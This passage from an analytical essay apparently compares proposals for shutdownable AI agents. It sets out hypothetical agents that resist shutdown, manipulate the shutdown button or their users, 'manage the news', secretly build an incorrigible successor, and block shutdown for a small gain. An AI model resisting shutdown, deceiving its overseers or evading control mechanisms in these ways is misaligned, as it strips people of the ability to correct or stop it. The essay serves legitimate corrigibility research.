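Its bigger weakness is that the agent may have no existing preference against Wentworth's swap. Suppose A1 is worth 1, A2 is worth 2 and B1 is worth 1, and manipulating the button lowers the total by 0.1 whatever happens. If nobody presses the button, the agent can expect 1 without the swap and 1.3 with it, because 20 of the 50 points are now A2. If somebody does, it can expect 1 without the swap and 0.9 with it. Neither option is at least as good in both cases, so Timestep Dominance doesn't rule the swap out. If manipulation didn't lower the total,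 the rule would require the swap.

A commenter on Wentworth's post argued that Thornley's approach allows the agent not to trammel but doesn't forbid trammelling. The commenter also doubted that gaps would last when the agent had a lot to gain, since someone who can't choose between two equally likely options would surely give up a dollar in one to gain a billion in the other. Thornley could answer that the agent will usually have a better use for the 0.1. That may often be true, but the swap benefits the agent by changing which situations end in a press, and honest work can't always bring as large a benefit. Thornley called his reply new thinking and was not yet confident in it.

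### Wentworth and Lorell's subagents

Wentworth and Lorell proposed their own design in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (January 2024), after discussions with Thornley and Petersen. Their AI contains two subagents, one pursuing the AI's ordinary goal and the other pursuing shutdown. The AI acts only if both agree, and otherwise takes a default action, such as doing nothing.

In the simplest version, the AI acts once, people either press the button or don't, and the AI acts again. The ordinary subagent plans as if an intervention from outside the world will keep the button unpressed, while the shutdown subagent plans as if one will press it. Each assumes that nothing else can affect the button's state. Wentworth and Lorell write these interventions with the do-operator from causal inference.

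The subagents then make a bet. The ordinary subagent promises to serve the shutdown goal if the button is pressed. It expects to lose nothing by this, because it plans as if there won't be a press. The shutdown subagent plans as if there will be one, and promises to serve the ordinary goal if there isn't. Once the button's state is known, the subagent that assumed correctly controls the AI. Before that, neither will give anything up to manipulate the button, since neither thinks it can affect whether the button is pressed. Each can also veto actions that would hurt its own goal, such as building a successor that ignores the button.

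This is also how the design is supposed to avoid trammelling. A commenter on the proposal asked why the subagents wouldn't trade a press in one situation for no press in another. Wentworth answered that the subagents will certainly make the bet on the button, because neither expects to lose anything by it, and that any other deal has to look good to both once that bet is in place.

Wentworth and Lorell admit several flaws. The AI has no reason to keep the button working or the operators alive, and wouldn't particularly care if its actions killed them as a side effect. A subagent might break out and act alone. The default action has to be safe, but the shutdown subagent will veto every alternative unless it can gain something by departing from the default. They are least sure of the central claim that the AI won't manipulate the button, because the AI might acquire a reason to manipulate it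 by making bets with outsiders.

Thornley raised two objections in the comments. The first was that each subagent has to be badly mistaken about the chance of shutdown, which may be hard to arrange and may distort its other beliefs. Wentworth agreed. Another commenter had noted that the AI would lose money by betting that the button's state is unrelated to whether people press it.

Thornley's second objection was that the vetoes might block long-term investments. Suppose an investment costs 1 now and pays 10 at every later step. The shutdown subagent expects to stop before the first payment, so it counts only the cost and vetoes the investment. Wentworth replied that the shutdown subagent has a different utility function and might not count the cost. This answers the example but makes that function more work to design, and the proposal assumes someone has already designed it.

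### Utility indifference and managing the news

Stuart Armstrong's utility indifference method uses a single agent with complete preferences and adjusts its utility. If nobody presses the shutdown button, the agent gets its ordinary utility. If somebody does, it gets its utility from shutting down plus a correction that makes a press worth as much, on average, as no press. For example, if the agent expects a utility of 10 without a press and 2 from shutting down, the correction is 8.

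The balance is fragile, because the agent would gain by preventing a press if the correction were 7 and by causing one if it were 9. According to Thornley's theorems, agents with complete preferences will often do one or the other, even when they have to give something up to do it. He claims that his proposal avoids this problem because a preferential gap remains when either option is improved, and so doesn't need an exact balance.

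Even a perfect correction leaves a problem that Soares and colleagues called "managing the news" in their 2015 paper. Suppose the agent has a business deal that will pay 10 or nothing with equal odds, and it will learn the outcome before the money is due. It expects 5 if nobody presses the button, and the correction makes a press worth 5 as well. Now suppose the agent wires the button so that news of failure triggers a press. If there is no press, the deal must have succeeded, so the agent expects 10 in that case. The correction then raises the value of a press to 10 too, which doubles the agent's expected utility without making the deal any more likely to succeed.

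Wentworth and Lorell's design avoids this problem. A subagent that treats the button's state as fixed from outside learns nothing about the deal from that state, so it still expects 5 and gains nothing from the wiring.

Thornley's answer to the fragility problem doesn't carry over as easily. Timestep Dominance compares what the agent can expect if shutdown comes at each possible time. If shutdown comes before the money is due, the agent gets nothing from the deal with or without the wiring. If it comes later, the agent can expect 10 with the wiring and 5 without, so Timestep Dominance favours the wiring when it is free. Wentworth's swap works the same way, by arranging for the button to be pressed in the situations that were going badly. Thornley could block both by borrowing the do-operator and asking what would happen if something outside the agent's control fixed the time of shutdown.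 This would bring his proposal closer to Wentworth and Lorell's, though his agent could keep accurate beliefs about how likely shutdown is.

### Gillen's conditional goal

In 2025 Gillen suggested a design in which the agent does have preferences about shutdown. The agent makes a plan, which goes through a validation step, and shuts down if the plan fails. Thornley first thought the agent would have to believe it couldn't influence the result. Gillen said that the agent would know it could cheat but wouldn't want to, just as you wouldn't rig a medical test to come out negative when you need the true result to decide what to do next.

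EJT then asked what the agent's preferences over outcomes would look like. He usually argues that a useful agent with no preference about shutdown would need incomplete preferences. Gillen replied that his agent didn't have to lack a preference about shutdown. It could prefer to continue and still shut down, because it would value the information it got from the test. He thinks that removing preferences between shutting down and continuing is unnatural and creates other problems.

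Gillen's design would avoid trammelling, since it has no gaps to fill. But the agent would have to care whether its plan was really a good one, just as a patient wants an accurate test because they want to be well. Gillen intends the design to work even when the agent's main goal is badly specified. That requires training to get the conditional part of the goal right, whereas Thornley's proposal aims to let people switch off an agent whose goals came out wrong.

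## Would such an agent accept shutdown and still be useful?

Suppose training works, and the agent obeys Timestep Dominance from then on. It will reliably accept shutdown only if every way of resisting is timestep-dominated by some way of not resisting. Thornley expects this to hold because resistance uses up resources. Critics have looked for cases where resisting uses no resources, or where it also helps the agent achieve its goals.

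### Cheap and accidental resistance

One commenter on the 2024 post imagined a superhumanly persuasive model choosing between two ways to finish a sentence. Both serve its current goal equally well, but one also makes the user more reluctant to press the shutdown button. Over many such choices, the model could talk its users out of shutting it down without any extra effort.

Thornley agreed that if the two sentences really had the same drawbacks for the agent, it wouldn't prefer the harmless one. It wouldn't prefer the manipulative one either, so it would choose randomly and wouldn't reliably delay shutdown. He also hoped that people could attach at least a small drawback to preventing shutdown. In 2025 he suggested that developers could train agents to dislike resisting shutdown, since even a weak and patchy dislike counts as a drawback, and could pledge to stop trading with agents they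 catch resisting.

The first reply works only if the manipulative sentence and the alternative serve the agent's goal exactly equally well. But a user who has come to trust the model may also give it more computing power, and then the manipulative sentence serves the goal better. The later suggestions depend on trainers foreseeing or noticing the manipulation, which is hard when the persuasion is subtle.

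Thornley himself raised the next case, in which an agent that makes money builds a lemonade stand on top of the shutdown button because that is the best place to sell lemonade. The agent isn't trying to prevent shutdown, so this isn't resistance as Thornley defines it, but nobody can reach the button. In the 2025 paper, Thornley replaces the stand with a paperclip factory and recommends having several separate ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance.

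That deals with the lemonade stand, but the AI safety researcher Max Harms described a worse case in an exchange on the LessWrong page *All of EJT's Comments + Replies*. To make paperclips, his agent burns the biosphere for fuel and builds factories that can withstand weapons, because the best factory designs happen to be sturdy. It would do this even if nobody could switch it off. Spare buttons protect against separate accidents, but this single plan could put all the buttons and the people who would press them out of reach.

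Harms also questioned whether TD-agents would misbehave openly. Posting as EJT, Thornley had argued that such an agent wouldn't spend resources on manipulating people subtly, because crude manipulation takes fewer and achieves at least as much no matter when shutdown comes. He expected operators to notice the crude manipulation and press the button. Harms replied that subtle manipulation may simply work better. For example, someone trying to gain control of a company usually isn't worried about being killed, but will probably be patient and subtle anyway.

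Harms's argument is stronger than Thornley's reply. Timestep Dominance keeps an agent from being subtle only to avoid shutdown. But people also resist manipulation when they notice it, so the agent has another reason to hide what it is doing. This weakens several of Thornley's other replies, which also depend on a misbehaving agent being easy to catch.

### Greenblatt's secret successor

Greenblatt's counterexample is a TD-agent called Clippy that wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run. Clippy can openly or secretly build a successor that pursues paperclips regardless of the consequences and has no shutdown button. If people find out, they will shut Clippy down and fight the successor.

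Under Timestep Dominance, Clippy ignores the first effect but not the second. If Clippy stays on long enough to finish the successor, it will still get more paperclips by keeping the successor secret, so building it openly doesn't timestep-dominate building it in secret. Once the successor is running, shutting Clippy down doesn't change the number of paperclips.

Thornley called this a nice point. He replied that if Clippy built the successor openly and people still left it running, this would suggest that they were willing to cooperate, which would bode well for Clippy's plans. Greenblatt thought it unclear why people would leave Clippy running in such an unlikely situation. Greenblatt's claim was that one failure of the guarantee probably meant there were others, not that this exact case was realistic.

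Greenblatt also considered a fix in which people would commit to a tiny chance of leaving the AI on no matter what it did and letting it do as it liked. An openly built successor would then do well in the cases where Clippy survived. But Greenblatt argued that if we could make an AI care about such a remote possibility, we could make it safe in simpler ways, such as training it to predict what we would have wanted it to do if humanity had agreed not to build AI before solving alignment.

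In the 2025 paper Thornley discusses a related problem, which he credits to Greenblatt and the philosopher Christian Tarsney. An agent may take the fact that it resisted and survived as evidence of its own power, and so expect to achieve more:

| Option | Total if shutdown comes at step 2 | Total if shutdown comes at step 3 | Chance of lasting until step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% |
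| Resist with many resources | 0 | 10 | 90% |
| Resist with few resources | 0 | 11 | 10.01% |

Allowing shutdown doesn't dominate either serious or feeble resistance. But feeble resistance dominates serious resistance, because surviving after a feeble effort is even stronger evidence that the agent is powerful. Thornley concludes that the agent will at most make a token attempt, which raises its chance of survival by a hundredth of a percentage point. He adds that this kind of evidence will matter less as the agent learns how powerful it is, while the drawbacks of resisting will remain.

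This is a good answer when the agent's only reason to resist is what it would learn by surviving, and when low-effort resistance rarely works. Clippy has another reason, which is that secrecy protects the successor, and a careless attempt at secrecy would protect it less. Clippy would want secrecy even if it already knew exactly how powerful it was.

### Agents that build or pay other agents

Clippy's successor is one case of a broader question. Before reading Thornley's proposal, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy asked him whether a new agent would inherit the incomplete preferences of the agent that built it. martinkunev asked about a robot that makes nanobots. If shutting down the robot doesn't also shut down the nanobots, people may have to press a separate button for each one. Thornley replied that the point was important and that he was "not fully satisfied" with how his proposal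 handled it.

His 2024 idea was to train agents to create only corrigible subagents and not to care about what happens after their own shutdown. Corrigible and incorrigible subagents behave much the same until people want to shut everything down. The original agent expects to be shut down soon after that, so it would have little reason to prefer incorrigible subagents. The training would remove Clippy's interest in paperclips made after its shutdown. But if Clippy stayed on for a long time, it would still gain from a successor that people didn't know to fight.

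Harms objected that agents that maximise money are easier to build than agents with Thornley's special preferences, so we should expect an agent that builds other agents to build the money-maximising kind unless it is told not to. Training it to follow such instructions brings back the problems Thornley wanted to avoid, in which training rewards the wrong behaviour or the agent learns the wrong lesson from it.

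In 2025 Thornley answered that the easiest way for an agent to make a new agent is to copy itself, and that the copies would have the same preferences. Changing the preferences while keeping the abilities would probably take further training. The agent would then have an alignment problem of its own, and people could watch for this kind of training. This answers Kosoy's question for exact copies, but an agent could also use an existing model that never had Thornley's training. The reply also doesn't resolve the problem of martinkunev's nanobots, because a thousand copies that each accept shutdown still need a thousand shutdown signals, unless one signal reaches them all.

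A commenter suggested that agents could also make resistance profitable by compensating each other for it, and Thornley worked through how this might happen. Suppose agents A and B have similar goals, so each gains if the other stays on. A offers to compensate B for whatever it loses by resisting shutdown. The offer may help A's goals at some shutdown time, and B loses nothing by accepting. Timestep Dominance therefore doesn't rule out A making the offer or B accepting it, and B can make A the same offer.

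Thornley thought the worry was realistic. He replied that A wouldn't pay to hide the offer, so people could notice it and shut A down, and B would then have no reason to resist. But the commenter had also suggested that the money might come from a third party without the preferences Thornley proposes. That party might well pay for secrecy, and shutting A down wouldn't stop the payments. Thornley had separately warned that other agents might be able to manipulate TD-agents very cheaply, and said he hadn't thought much about it.

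### Can a TD-agent do useful work?

Greenblatt suspected that any absolute constraint of this kind would cripple the agent, though he was less certain of this than of his other objections. He noted that an agent with no preferences beyond Timestep Dominance would have no reason to invest. Further preferences might lead it to resist shutdown.

Thornley asked which cases Greenblatt had in mind, and pointed out that the rule allows long-term investment. For example, suppose an agent can either Spend, which yields 1 at the first step and nothing afterwards, or Invest, which yields nothing at first and 10 at every later step. Spend is better if shutdown comes at step 2, and Invest is better if it comes any later. Neither option dominates the other, so the agent needs another rule to choose between them. In 2024 Thornley suggested choosing the remaining option with the highest expected total, which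 favours Invest.

Harms thought that in most choices, no option would dominate another. The agent would then need some other way to choose, and he expected almost every way to be catastrophic. Thornley replied that Timestep Dominance was only meant to stop the agent from resisting shutdown, and that the agent could use expected utility to make its other choices.

A small change to Leave versus Block shows why that reply isn't enough. Suppose blocking the button also helps the agent's work slightly, raising Block's total at step 3 from 2 to 3.1. Leave still gives 3, so it no longer dominates. The agent then compares expected totals, which are 1.2 for Leave and 2.79 for Block, and blocks the button. Under the 2024 rule, a slight advantage at one shutdown time is enough to bring back the reasoning Thornley wanted to exclude.

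Another commenter objected that it is irrational for an agent to care about every obstacle to its goals except shutdown. The commenter argued that designers would have to leave a gap in the agent's model of the world or in its motives, even though being shut down has much in common with being stopped by an enemy or an accident. Thornley replied that his agents can improve their model of the world and plan ahead as usual. Their preferences are incomplete, but he thinks rationality doesn't require complete preferences.

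His post also shows how an agent can treat shutdown differently from other dangers. In his example, a robot knows that someone will press its shutdown button at step 6. If it crosses a busy road now, it has a 50% chance of earning 1 at each of the five steps before shutdown and a 50% chance of being hit by a car and earning only 1 in total, for an expected total of 3. If it spends one step waiting for a gap in the traffic, it is sure to earn 4. Shutdown comes at the same time either way, so Timestep Dominance requires the robot to wait.

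This works because a trajectory's length depends on when the robot receives the shutdown signal, and a robot lying broken in the road hasn't received one. But if someone cuts the robot's power supply, it hasn't received one either. Unless cutting the power counts as a shutdown signal, the robot could have as much reason to guard its power supply as to avoid cars. If operators rely on several ways to stop an agent, as Thornley recommends, its training has to cover all of them.

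### Why Thornley accepts recklessness

An agent that doesn't care about causing its own shutdown will sometimes do things that make shutdown very likely. In the 2025 version of Thornley's example, an agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing. If it is still on after that, it earns another $100.

| Option | Total if shutdown comes at step 2 | Total if shutdown comes at step 3 | Chance of early shutdown | Expected total |
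|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | $1 | $101 | 1% | $100 |
| Steal | $2 | $102 | 99% | $3 |

Steal is better by a dollar at each shutdown time, so the agent steals, although this costs its user $97 on average.

Thornley argues that an agent that lets people shut it down has to behave this way. Suppose people already want to shut the agent down. It can Disable the button, which takes time and leaves it with $1 but makes early shutdown unlikely, or it can Focus on its job, earn $2 and almost certainly be shut down. Disable has the same payoffs and probabilities as Work, and Focus has the same ones as Steal, so an agent that cares only about money and chooses Work must also choose Disable.

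His solution is to shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing. If this lowers the value of Steal at the first step from 2 to 0, Work is better at both shutdown times. The agent will still prefer Focus to Disable, because neither involves theft. Developers could keep correcting the agent this way, and would have to get only its attitude to shutdown right on the first try.

The argument is convincing for theft, because people can punish it and repay the loss. It is less reassuring when a single reckless act does permanent harm, because the agent's willingness to shut down afterwards doesn't undo the harm.

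### What Neutrality+ changes

The 2025 paper replaces the unsettled tie-breaker with Neutrality+. Under this rule, the agent works out how good each option would be if shutdown came at each possible time, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest sum. It ignores how its choice affects the chance of each shutdown time.

Thornley derives this rule in stages. He first extends POST from trajectories to lotteries, using three conditions:

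- The agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible trajectory of the first to some possible trajectory of the second.
- Its preferences never go in a circle.
- If it ever has a preference between lotteries whose possible lengths only partly overlap, it has one in the clearest cases, where one option is better in nearly all circumstances and worse in none. Thornley shows that such preferences would go in a circle, so the agent can't have any.

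Adding the rule from his ice cream example, against paying to shift the odds, gives Neutrality. To get from Neutrality to Neutrality+, Thornley assumes that the agent has ordinary expected-utility preferences among trajectories of the same length. Trainers then set an exchange rate between lengths. For example, they can train the agent to be indifferent between two 50-50 gambles, one that pays an extra dollar if its life is short and one that pays it if its life is long. Finally, he assumes that preference and indifference are both transitive, and that an agent indifferent between two options stays indifferent when the same third lottery is mixed into both.

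Suppose an agent can choose Exploit, which gives a total of $1 whether shutdown comes at the earlier or the later of two times, or Invest, which gives $0 if shutdown comes earlier and $3 if it comes later. Neutrality alone doesn't settle the choice between them, but it does favour Invest over an option that gives $0 and $2.50. At the agreed exchange rate, the agent is indifferent between that option and $1.25 at both times, which Neutrality favours over Exploit. The agent therefore chooses Invest, which also has the higher sum across the two times, $3 against $2.

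This improves on the 2024 rule. In the altered version of Leave versus Block, Leave now wins by 4 to 3.1. The small advantage at one shutdown time no longer outweighs the larger loss at the other, which answers part of Harms's objection about tie-breaking.

Neutrality+ also makes some of the remaining problems more definite. When the agent takes survival as evidence of power, allowing shutdown scores 4, a serious attempt to resist scores 10, and a token attempt scores 11. Neutrality+ therefore requires the agent to resist, whereas Neutrality left the choice open. In the costly version of Wentworth's swap, doing nothing scores 2 and manipulating the button scores 2.2, so the agent makes the swap.

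Thornley admits that his agents can have reason to manage the news. In his example, an agent can build a robot that will prevent the agent's shutdown only if the news is good. If the robot is free, building it raises the sum from 4.5 to about 5.3. If the robot costs $1, building it lowers the sum to about 3.3, so the agent won't. Thornley expects such arrangements to be costly enough in practice to deter agents, and the cheapest ones to be easy for people to spot. But with his numbers, the agent would build any robot that cost less than about 42 cents. Harms's point about subtlety also applies here.

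The exchange rate creates another problem when trainers want a patient agent, because they have to give more weight to long lives, as if early shutdown were unlikely. If they give early shutdown a weight of 1% and late shutdown 99%, Leave scores 2.98 in the altered case and Block scores about 3.07, so the agent blocks the button again. A more patient agent will resist shutdown for a smaller later benefit.

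Fixed weights can also make the agent less useful. Suppose there is a 99% chance that its operators will shut it down before an investment pays off. Exploit then earns $1 for certain, while Invest earns 3 cents on average. An agent that follows Neutrality+ with equal weights still chooses Invest.

Thornley notes that the new rule gives the agent complete preferences over nearly all the choices it will face in use, where every shutdown time remains possible. But the rule violates Independence, the principle that mixing the same third lottery into two options shouldn't change which one you prefer. Agents that violate Independence can also be money-pumped, so the agent could still have a reason to change its own preferences. Thornley replies that changing them would be difficult and use up resources, and that people would probably notice.

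### Harms's alternative

In June 2024 Harms proposed training AI directly for corrigibility as its only goal, an approach he calls CAST (Corrigibility as Singular Target). Such an agent would want to help the people in charge correct it. It would therefore obey them and accept shutdown without trainers having to specify those behaviours separately. Wilbin, summarising an interview with Harms, describes such an AI as having no views about how the world ought to be, and says no AI company is working on the strategy.

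Harms argues that corrigibility is a fairly simple idea, and that a nearly corrigible agent will help people fix its remaining flaws. He grants that his proposal, CAST, doesn't stop training from rewarding the wrong things or teaching the agent the wrong lessons. Thornley doubts that corrigibility is simple if it includes obedience, since what counts as obeying depends on what people want. He accepts that a truly corrigible agent would be better than one that merely allows shutdown, but thinks developers are more likely to succeed if they start with his training method. They could then try to make the agent corrigible by shaping its preferences among trajectories of the same length.

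In arguing for this order, Thornley gives the example of an agent repairing its shutdown button. Suppose a proper repair means connecting ten wires, but training has left the agent with an urge that connecting nine will satisfy. An agent that wants to stay on has a reason to stop at nine, while Thornley's agent gains nothing by leaving the button broken. But his agent still needs a reason to make the repair, because the work uses up resources. Trainers would have to teach it to value the repair itself, which requires some of the corrigibility training that Harms recommends.
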